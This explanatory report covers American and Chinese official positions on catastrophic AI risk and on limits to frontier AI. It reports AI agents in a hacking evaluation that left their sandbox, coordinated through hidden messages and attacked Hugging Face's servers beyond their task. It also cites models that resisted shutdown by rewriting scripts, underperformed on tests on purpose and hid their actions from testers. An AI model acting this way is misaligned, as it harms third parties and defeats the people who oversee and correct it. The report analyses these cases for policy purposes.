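# US and Chinese positions on AI risk warnings, and whether either would join international limits on frontier AI

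## What are the warnings, and what restraint do they call for?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Companies in the United States and China do nearly all of that work, so a limit that excluded either country would restrain little of it. During 2026, researchers and executives at the leading American companies warned publicly that AI could cause mass death, a lasting loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. Several asked for their own industry to slow down. Only governments can require a company's competitors, at home and abroad, to slow down with it.

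Building a frontier model takes a lot of compute, the processing power used to train or run AI. Engineers measure it in chips or in total arithmetic operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training produces a large file of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. Some developers keep this file private and sell access to the model. Others publish it, making the model open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight. A developer can't take back a published file, so any restraint on an open-weight model has to come before its release.

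The warnings describe a few main routes to catastrophe. One is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for high scores, and a model can learn to get those scores in ways nobody intended. Alignment is the work of making a system's behaviour match what people want, and current methods do this imperfectly.

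Another route runs through AI that improves its successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote in June 2026 that AI already produces most of the code at major AI companies; he runs Anthropic, one of those companies. If AI took over the research as well, each generation could speed up the next until human checks fell behind. The feared end point is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. (Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general, which is a different thing.)

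Misuse is a risk even without misalignment, because a perfectly obedient model would follow orders from someone who wants to cripple a power grid or make a biological weapon.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Each AI agent (a model that acts on a computer over many steps) had to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of data as proof. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards for the test and intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks before July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

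Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Some carried on after noting in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task.

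Most of the agents had already obtained the string through a shortcut. Their reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they got it, and METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how that program worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for ready-made solutions. Either way, the attack was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check. The company's monitoring flagged the attack on 19 July, eight days after it began, although one of the company's teams had seen an earlier message board in late May.

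The investigators, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. The company supplied the data and could strike out non-public information. There was so much material that the investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The figures are therefore approximate, but the central facts are secure because OpenAI published the same account despite having every reason to prefer a milder one.

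OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", delayed some of its training runs and said it would slow capability development when its safeguards needed time to catch up. At about the same time, Anthropic announced that its own models had broken out of test environments and reached real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

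### Warnings from inside the companies

A week after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, but left open whether development should be slowed. More than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed within a day (Nolan, 2026). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

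The tone of the warnings changed on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." The post reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic then backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on overseeing advanced models, said concern tends to rise with seniority.

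On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), for two reasons. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He also argued that the Hugging Face agents had been harmless only because they weren't capable enough, and that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

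Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops frontier models, replied within about an hour that "Dario is right". He had signed a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but had not since joined the industry's own calls for a slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier development. In an interview released that day, he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct and the details needed working through. Mok (2026) collected these replies in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* and remarked that they looked almost coordinated.

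### What Amodei asked for

Amodei's plan has three steps. In the first, every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so that they can check safety commitments, report incidents and examine both how the company trains its models and the finished product. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, regardless of what its competitors did. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law hinders such agreements. In the third, the United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", paying close attention to whether anyone could verify compliance.

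He uses "pacing" to mean that models would keep improving, but companies would have to take the time to align and safeguard each one, and outsiders would have to confirm that they had. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He says he did not support a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to show the faults that researchers now need to study.

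The essay called for coordination with China, but it also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Amodei sees no contradiction between the two. An earlier Anthropic paper on AI leadership in 2028 argued that the United States would be most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it first secured its lead in compute. The state-backed Global Times saw the essay as a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, 2026, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*).

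In a second essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again wanted coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", the rules that ban or require a license for selling technology such as advanced chips to another country. He called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had recommended similar steps to the whole industry. Amodei's new request was for legislation, including "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

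### Six forms of restraint

Restraint can mean any deliberate limit on building or using frontier AI, and people who call for it often mean very different things. The table lists six forms, from the least to the most demanding for a government. Dialogue comes first because the other forms depend on it, though it limits nothing by itself.

| Form of restraint | Example |
|---|---|
| Dialogue | American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. |
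| Incident warnings | The incident channel, a direct line that the two governments agreed on in September 2026, lets each warn the other of a serious AI incident. |
| Shared testing methods | Evaluators in both countries would run the same test of whether a model helps a novice to make a pathogen. |
| Bans on particular uses | No state would let an AI system decide to launch a nuclear weapon. |
| Ceilings on compute or capability | No developer would train a model with more than an agreed number of FLOP. |
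| A halt | An open letter of March 2023 asked all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. |

The demand rises because a government has more to lose if others cheat. Reporting an accident risks embarrassment, but observing a ceiling means giving up capability that a rival may keep building in secret. The draft treaties for ceilings and halts therefore devote much of their text to inspection. Amodei's programme sits in the upper middle of the table, because its embedded evaluators are a demanding version of shared testing and its speed limits are a ceiling on capability. He rejects the measure in the last row.

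How strict a measure is doesn't determine whether it is legally binding. States could agree to a halt in a political statement, or use a treaty to require something as modest as incident warnings. A political statement records what leaders say they intend, and a state that departs from it breaks no law. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither country took on a legal duty. A binding limit is one a state is legally required to keep, under a treaty or its own law. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each and gave each side the right to inspect the other.

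Company promises are weaker than either. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks. Until a law requires embedded evaluators, Anthropic could drop its commitment to them too. Commercial pressure works against all such promises, because a company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors.

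### Doubts about the warnings

Many people do not believe the warnings or the people who give them. Some critics call the warnings speculative. Nobody can test an estimate like Hubinger's, and Mok objects that even the best-placed experts are offering a seemingly arbitrary percentage over an equally arbitrary period. Axios urged its readers to take the researchers seriously but conceded that claims this vague are impossible to validate. Some earlier warnings have also proved false. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was only months away.

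The break-in is the best reply to this complaint, because it actually happened. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, the METR investigator Ajeya Cotra called it a major warning shot and possibly the last one. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described it as the first publicly known attack that an autonomous system of AI agents had designed and carried out; the column's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Others distrust how companies and reporters tell the story. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted in Fortune (2026), warned that phrases like "going rogue" make control even harder than it already is, and the same article raised the concern that such talk lets the people who build these systems escape responsibility.

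Seth's point is fair, but it doesn't refute the evidence. OpenAI's agents escaped an enclosure that OpenAI had built to hold them, and they cooperated at scale without being told to. Expecting such behavior to lead to extinction requires accepting a forecast that capability will grow much faster than the means of controlling it. Amodei makes that forecast, and it is reasonable to plan for it, but no incident so far proves it.

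Second, critics suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that only large incumbents could bear. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was about to sell shares. He asks why the industry should police itself. The share sale, on 19 November, raised more than $81 billion, the largest such offering ever, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. In China, scholars at Fudan University have examined the gap between Anthropic's safety claims and its commercial interests, and a Tsinghua researcher whom Stan cites observed that Anthropic competes directly with Chinese open-source models.

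Self-interest explains some of this behaviour poorly. Coxon gave up his job and denied that his warning was a marketing stunt. Altman put off a share sale. Axios reporters had spoken with dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly frightened. Not all of Anthropic's critics think it exaggerates. The day before the share sale, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a protest saying that the company takes severe risks. The protest now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates.

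Anthropic's motives matter more in judging the remedies than in judging its warning. Embedded evaluators reduce its secrecy and help outsiders expose its failings, whereas chip restrictions do it little harm and slow its Chinese competitors. Krasodomski (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the London think tank Chatham House. He would take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. The case for export controls may still be sound, but it needs support from people who do not compete with the companies that the controls would hold back.

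## What does the US government say about catastrophic AI risk?

The US government has no single stated position on catastrophic AI risk. President Donald Trump ridicules the idea that AI will kill everyone, while departments under him test whether models could help someone build a weapon. His administration consistently holds that the United States must stay ahead of China and that no international body should govern AI.

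### Before 2026

Under Joe Biden, officials said openly that AI might cause a catastrophe. In November 2023 the United States, China and 26 other countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that frontier models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Biden's executive order a month earlier required developers to report safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it listed the ability to evade human control among the dangers. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute to study these dangers. Biden also wanted the United States to lead in AI. He restricted chip sales to China, and his October 2024 national security memorandum made leading the world in safe AI a goal.

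As a candidate, Trump told Fox Business that AI was perhaps the most dangerous thing out there, though he was talking largely about faked videos. He revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed his own order, which made "global AI dominance" the aim.

Vice President JD Vance explained the change to foreign leaders at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He told them he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, and that the future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He added that this did not mean abandoning all safety concerns. He mainly objected to rules that might kill a young industry, and he suspected that large companies asked for such rules to protect themselves from competitors. China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain did not.

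Vance sounded less certain that May. When the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the US government could pause AI if it got out of hand, Vance said he didn't know. He said that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI.

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, is the fullest statement of the administration's policy from that year. It says that the inner workings of frontier systems are poorly understood, and recommends federal research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and control. It also tells the Commerce Department to evaluate frontier models for their potential use in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It does not discuss a lasting loss of human control. The section on diplomacy says that bodies such as the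 UN and the G7 have promoted burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took that complaint to the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," he said. He called social equity, climate catastrophism and "so-called existential risk" ideological fixations that endanger progress. He again rejected global governance at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

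A day before Kratsios's speech, Trump told the General Assembly that AI could be dangerous as well as great. He also promised an AI system to help verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never had inspectors.

### Trump in September 2026

On 13 September, the day after Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, a reporter asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump, who was at the Irish Open golf tournament at his resort in Doonbeg, answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He said "we can put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on "negative forces", which he didn't name, who were "bringing up things that won't happen". Later that day a reporter asked if he was trying to minimise the risks. He said, "I'm not downplaying," and added that AI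 would do far more good than bad. AsiaOne republished the Associated Press story on these exchanges as *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

According to the same story, Trump argued that winning would help address the risks, but this is the reporters' paraphrase. The quoted words, "whoever wins AI wins", are about the importance of winning and make no claim about safety.

Trump was blunter on Truth Social, where he attacked Amodei by name and described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and argued that China would gain most from a slowdown, according to *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026). He came closest to outright denial in a second post, on 21 September. He wrote that the people who now expected AI to kill everyone were the same people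 who had predicted death from global warming, and that their new warning was "more of a Hoax" than the old one. In the same post, reproduced in Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026), he wrote, "We will be careful, and that's why we have the Department of Justice". He added that the department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to", but that he himself would only encourage AI.

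The next day he read much of this post, lightly changed, to the UN General Assembly. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He also announced that government documents would now call the technology "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. He interrupted his joke about the name to say, "But we have to be careful," and then returned to it. The longest transcription is in Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Its wording may not be exact, because Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, could find no official transcript that day and noticed that news outlets' versions differed in places.

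Trump said in the speech that his administration had already used the Justice Department "very powerfully" on "this very subject", but he did not name the case. Prosecutors can deter a hacker or punish a negligent company, but they mostly act after the harm, so they are a poor defence against an irreversible loss of control over AI.

Two days later Xi Jinping came to the White House. That morning Trump posted that superintelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is" (The News International, *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi*, 2026). "It" might mean the American lead or the absence of new rules. The two readings differ little here, since Trump thought new rules would endanger the lead. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) presented the summit as a contrast between Xi, who urged safeguards, and Trump, who resisted curbs.

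On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of the leading technology companies for lunch. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia agreed to a voluntary safety accord, the Frontier Responsibility Joint Commitment, and Trump signed an order making the new name, "super intelligence", official. Regulators had 60 days to define the term, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Reporters then asked him who should be accountable when an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking, and he replied, "It's not AI, it's SI," according to Roll Call's transcript, *Press Gaggle* (2026). Asked what a bad actor could do with the technology, he began with what a good actor could do in medicine. When asked whether the companies' accord was binding, he said, "I think it's morally binding, yeah."

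### "Too super"

The new name makes Trump's later remarks harder to interpret. He uses it for everything from chatbots to weather models, so when he mentions SI, he may not mean the superintelligence that researchers fear. In October he called anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" the enemy. His order binds only federal agencies, however, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*.

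In mid-October, Trump said that SI can sometimes become "too super", and that this is what "we need to watch", according to *Трамп призвал не допустить, чтобы ИИ стал «слишком супер»* (2026) from the Russian state outlet RT. The quotes are translated back into English from Russian, but the remark still shows that his better-known November version was not a slip.

That version followed his trip to Shenzhen for the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In talks with Xi there on 19 November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, arguing that it could hamper innovation, while Xi asked that the technology stay under human control (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026). At a White House press conference the next day, Trump said of SI that "it may be too super". He also announced that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails", according to CBS News' *Trump holds White House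 news conference after meeting Xi and Putin* (2026), which described him as staunchly opposed to restrictions at home.

Within about two months, Trump went from "hoax" to "joint guardrails". His view probably changed less than those words suggest, because he had mentioned guardrails in Doonbeg in September, and even in the "hoax" post he had promised care. He was now willing to claim an agreement with China on the subject as an achievement, but he did not withdraw anything he had said about the people who give the warnings.

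### The rest of the government

Within the US government, Kratsios's office has taken the most consistent position and the one closest to the president's. It treats existential risk as an ideology and global governance as the practical threat. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made a related charge in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Trump has expressed the same suspicion more crudely, talking of negative forces and conspiracy.

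The Commerce Department is more practical. In June 2025 its secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre kept testing models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. This is a real finding about misuse, but it also suits an administration that prefers to find the danger in China.

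The Pentagon acknowledges that imperfectly aligned AI carries risks but considers moving too slowly a greater danger. In a January 2026 memo on making the armed forces "AI-first", its head, Pete Hegseth, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He was writing about how fast the military should adopt AI and did not mention extinction, but few officials have stated the tradeoff so plainly.

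Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent speaks about AI mainly as a negotiator. Bessent told CNBC during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 that the two countries would discuss how to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and he argued that such talks were possible because the United States was in the lead. But The Star's *Trump eyes China after brief Manila stop, seeking chemistry with Xi* (2026) reported a cabinet rift over China policy on the eve of the Shenzhen meeting.

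The US officials who speak most directly about extinction are members of Congress from both parties. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At a House hearing on China in June 2025, Representative Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Senator Bernie Sanders has warned repeatedly that people may lose control of AI. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed a federal programme to test advanced systems for the risk of loss of control.

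Congressional leaders are more guarded. After Amodei's essay, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said he wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", but also that nobody needed to panic and that losing America's edge over China would be a national security threat. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, called for decisive action to slow the pace of development. AsiaOne reported that neither offered concrete steps. None of these people can commit the United States to an international agreement, but a treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

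### Denial, or faith in winning?

On this record, the administration denies one danger from AI but accepts that another poses some risk, and it believes American leadership is the best protection against the second.

Trump denies that AI poses an extinction risk. He has said that the things critics describe won't happen and has called their warning a hoax. His promises to be careful are weak evidence to the contrary, because he has never said publicly what he would be careful about. The best evidence that he sees some risk is his remarks about SI becoming "too super." In them he concedes that a system could be too capable, which is the researchers' central worry, but the remarks are a few words long and no policy followed from them.

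On misuse, the second reading fits much better, because the US government acts as though AI could be dangerous. It has tested whether models can help with biological weapons and talked to Beijing about keeping models from terrorists. This autumn, the White House also recommended outside evaluators to the industry.

Nearly all of these statements reflect a belief that winning is itself the safeguard, though the officials mean different things by it. For Vance, a world under Chinese AI is the catastrophe, so staying ahead prevents it by definition. Bessent treats the lead as leverage to get China to negotiate. According to the Action Plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards, which would allow any American rules to spread with American products. Trump rarely goes beyond the slogan. Washington Examiner's *Trump says AI will probably kill jobs* (2026) records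 him already saying "We're leading China in AI" in May, two weeks before he visited Xi. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026), an online notice of his Fox News interview from Shenzhen, appears under a menu of top priorities that begins with "Lead the World in SI".

This argument is coherent when applied to China, since an American lead reduces the chance that Beijing uses superior AI to coerce others. People who fear extinction, including Amodei, also want to keep that lead. The argument is much weaker when applied to loss of control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were American, and OpenAI's lead over its Chinese competitors did nothing to contain them. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, told the Associated Press that without mutual slowing "we risk running the same race with China, which could be equally dangerous" (ABC11, *Trump downplays the need to check AI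 development*, 2026).

A lead could still protect people indirectly, by giving the leading country time to make its systems safe before anyone catches up. Amodei's case depends on this. But the time helps only if that country uses it to work on safety, and Trump has promised not to "stifle growth". He also told the UN that America leads China "by a lot". If that is true, the United States has more room to slow down than he admits.

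### Global rules and bilateral ones

The US and China announced the incident channel (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026) four days after Trump denounced a "globalist scheme" at the UN. The administration has given two reasons for opposing global rules, and whether the channel contradicts the speech depends on those reasons.

The first is sovereignty. Kratsios objects to "centralized control" by international bodies, but in the same speech he praised cooperation between statesmen. An agreement with Xi would create no such body and give no third country a vote, and Trump could leave it whenever he liked. A president who objects on these grounds can consistently reject the UN and still deal with Beijing, much as earlier presidents negotiated nuclear limits directly with Moscow. Even Trump's 2025 offer on biological weapons fits, because he proposed that the United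 States lead the effort.

The second reason, growth, is harder to reconcile with a bilateral deal. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation because it could hamper innovation, and a limit on training would hamper innovation just as much if only two countries signed it. This objection doesn't apply to the incident channel, because neither country has to slow development to use it. It might not apply to "joint guardrails" either, if they covered only terrorists and other outsiders. But it would apply to a ceiling on compute or capability. To accept one from Xi, Trump would have to give up the argument he has made against every proposal to slow American companies at home.

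## What does the Chinese government say about catastrophic AI risk?

Chinese regulators have written since 2024 that AI might one day compete with humans for control. In the autumn of 2026, Xi Jinping twice told Trump that AI must stay under human control. Neither Xi nor his regulators have asked developers to slow down. When American executives did, Chinese state media accused them of trying to hold China back.

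### Whose words count

Some Chinese government statements on AI risk carry far more weight than others, although foreign reports often attribute them all to "Beijing". A speech by Xi ranks highest, because officials throughout the system have to study and repeat it. Formal decisions of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, rank next and direct the work of ministries. In July 2024, for example, a Central Committee decision on reform called for a system of AI safety oversight. A regulator's framework shows what the responsible officials and their experts believe, but it has much less political force.

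*Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") is the Central Committee's journal of theory, where the Party explains to its officials how to think about a subject. An unusual statement there is significant, though most of its articles announce no policy. The Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Party's main newspaper, the People's Daily, ranks much lower, and its editorials are often more combative than anything the Foreign Ministry would say. Scholars who write in Chinese newspapers give their own opinions, though publication shows that an editor thought them safe to print.

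Two Chinese words are also easy to misread in translation. *Anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so a minister who calls for AI *anquan* may mean protection from foreign hackers. *Shikong* (失控) is the usual term for loss of control, but Chinese speakers also use it for everyday events such as a car skidding.

### Three frameworks

The clearest official descriptions of the risk are in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, has published a new version every September since 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In the table below, the first two rows follow the wording of Reuters' account in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), and the third draws on TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

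| Version | How AI might escape control | How the drafters treat the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control. | They could not rule it out in the future. |
| 2.0, September 2025 | The same might happen after a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. | They added a governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). |
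| 3.0, September 2026 | AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend (自加速态势), and some models have resisted shutdown, misled testers and broken into outside systems. | They want research towards shared rules on catastrophic risk (灾难性风险). |

The first of the three versions treats the danger as a future one, but the latest treats it as present. According to the latest version's preface, AI has begun to show recursive self-improvement (自我递归提升), and people need to watch whether the speed and direction of this improvement will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

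They also cite examples from industry reports. Some models refused an instruction to shut down and rewrote or disabled the script that would have stopped them. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Still others escaped isolation and broke into real outside systems to improve their test scores. The last example is recognisably the Hugging Face break-in, though the drafters name no company. They conclude that such behaviour makes AI harder to interrupt and safety tests harder to trust. Evaluators at METR or the British AI Security Institute would largely agree.

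A separate passage warns that an agent with a legitimate task might decide by itself to launch a cyberattack, and that in a severe case this could suddenly cause a large-scale incident.

Most of the document covers more ordinary problems, such as false answers, bias, poisoned data and leaks of personal information. It also makes innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). TC260 lists other countries' export controls among the inherent risks of AI because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. The same list includes models that deceive their testers. Both fit the broad meaning of *anquan*, which covers supply chain disruptions as well as models that don't follow instructions.

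The principle of "preventing loss of control" (*shikong*) is similarly broad. The document uses *shikong* for agents that misbehave, and elsewhere for a single robot that malfunctions in a warehouse or on a production line, so the term alone doesn't show concern about an AI takeover. Other passages are less ambiguous. They list the possibility that AI will escape human control (脱离人类控制) among its effects on society, and call for prompt action on risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展). An expert commentary on the regulator's website had already explained the 2025 principle in those terms, and referred to a scenario of "AI breaking loose".

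The framework is guidance. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that companies have no legal duty to follow it, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising them. He attributed the new emphasis on agents to a jump in capability since late 2025, when models moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so their online actions now affect the physical world.

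Some foreign observers suspect that Beijing writes such documents for them. In a Bloomberg column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) wrote that the third version also came out in English and was clearly aimed at Western audiences. That may be part of its purpose, but the 2024 version also had an English text, when far fewer people abroad were paying attention. The drafters also address much of the framework to Chinese developers and users, which suggests that it is not only a diplomatic gesture.

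### Xi on human control

Xi gave his fullest recent statement on AI risk on 17 July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He asked for close attention to risks that arise within AI (内生) and risks that follow from it (衍生), and said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times. He told Trump the same in Washington on 24 September, and again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's published record of the Shenzhen meeting is short and adds little.

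The phrase predates this year's alarm. A committee under China's science ministry used it in a set of ethical norms in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. It appeared again in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities.

Xi repeated the warning more often in 2026, and to different audiences. Official documents then repeated his words. Framework 3.0 opens with a sentence from his July speech, and its section on loss of control shares a long passage, word for word, with the essay that Qiushi published in November. The speech, the framework and the essay are therefore not fully independent signs of concern. Still, the repetition has practical effects in China, where an official who wants money or staff for work on loss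 of control can now quote the country's leader.

The formula describes a result but not how to achieve it. A government could develop AI as fast as possible and still claim to follow the formula, as long as a person remained in charge. Xi's July speech made four points, the first about openness and innovation and the second about risk. None of the four sets a limit on AI capability.

Xi also doesn't say which humans should have control. Thorbecke thinks his words reflect a self-interest in maintaining order. That self-interest makes his concern more believable, because a ruling party that has spent decades securing its control over the army, the press and the internet has good reason to dislike a technology its operators can't control. It also means that some of what Xi calls control, such as censoring a chatbot's answers, would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

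Xi has said more than Trump about keeping AI under control, and he has never publicly ridiculed people who warn about AI's risks. But he has offered no more than Trump has on slowing AI development.

### The Qiushi essay

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Qiushi published the starkest warning so far in a Party journal, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance", 2026). The essay is often known in English as "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", the title of an extract posted on the journal's website on 27 November.

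The journal names the author as "Qing Yuan" (青原) and gives no post or institution. This is probably a pen name, which Party publications often use for articles by their staff or by officials, so an outsider can't tell how senior the writer was.

The warning is one sentence in a long essay by Qing Yuan. It follows a description of faked recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on the water and power systems of several cities in 2026, and autonomous weapons that could speed up a war. Qing Yuan calls it "more alarming" (更令人警惕的是) that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, which could even threaten human survival (威胁人类生存).

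The Chinese phrase translated here as "intelligence explosion" is 智能爆发. Writers who mean the technical idea, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, more often use 智能爆炸. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post, that some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发 more loosely as an "intelligence burst". The wording matters little here, because Qing Yuan wrote one paragraph earlier that advanced agents show signs of continuous self-evolution (持续自我进化), and the danger to human survival is explicit on either reading.

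Qing Yuan argues for international cooperation because such risks cross borders quickly and no country can manage them alone. The essay mostly blames others for the failure to cooperate. It says that negotiations take years while the technology changes by the month, and that poorer countries have little say because a few rich ones hold 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital, figures it credits to the World Bank. It also says that "individual countries", an obvious reference to the United States, have imposed round after round of export controls and formed exclusive clubs outside the UN. According to Qing Yuan, the resulting distrust between the great powers has held up work on military AI and joint risk assessment.

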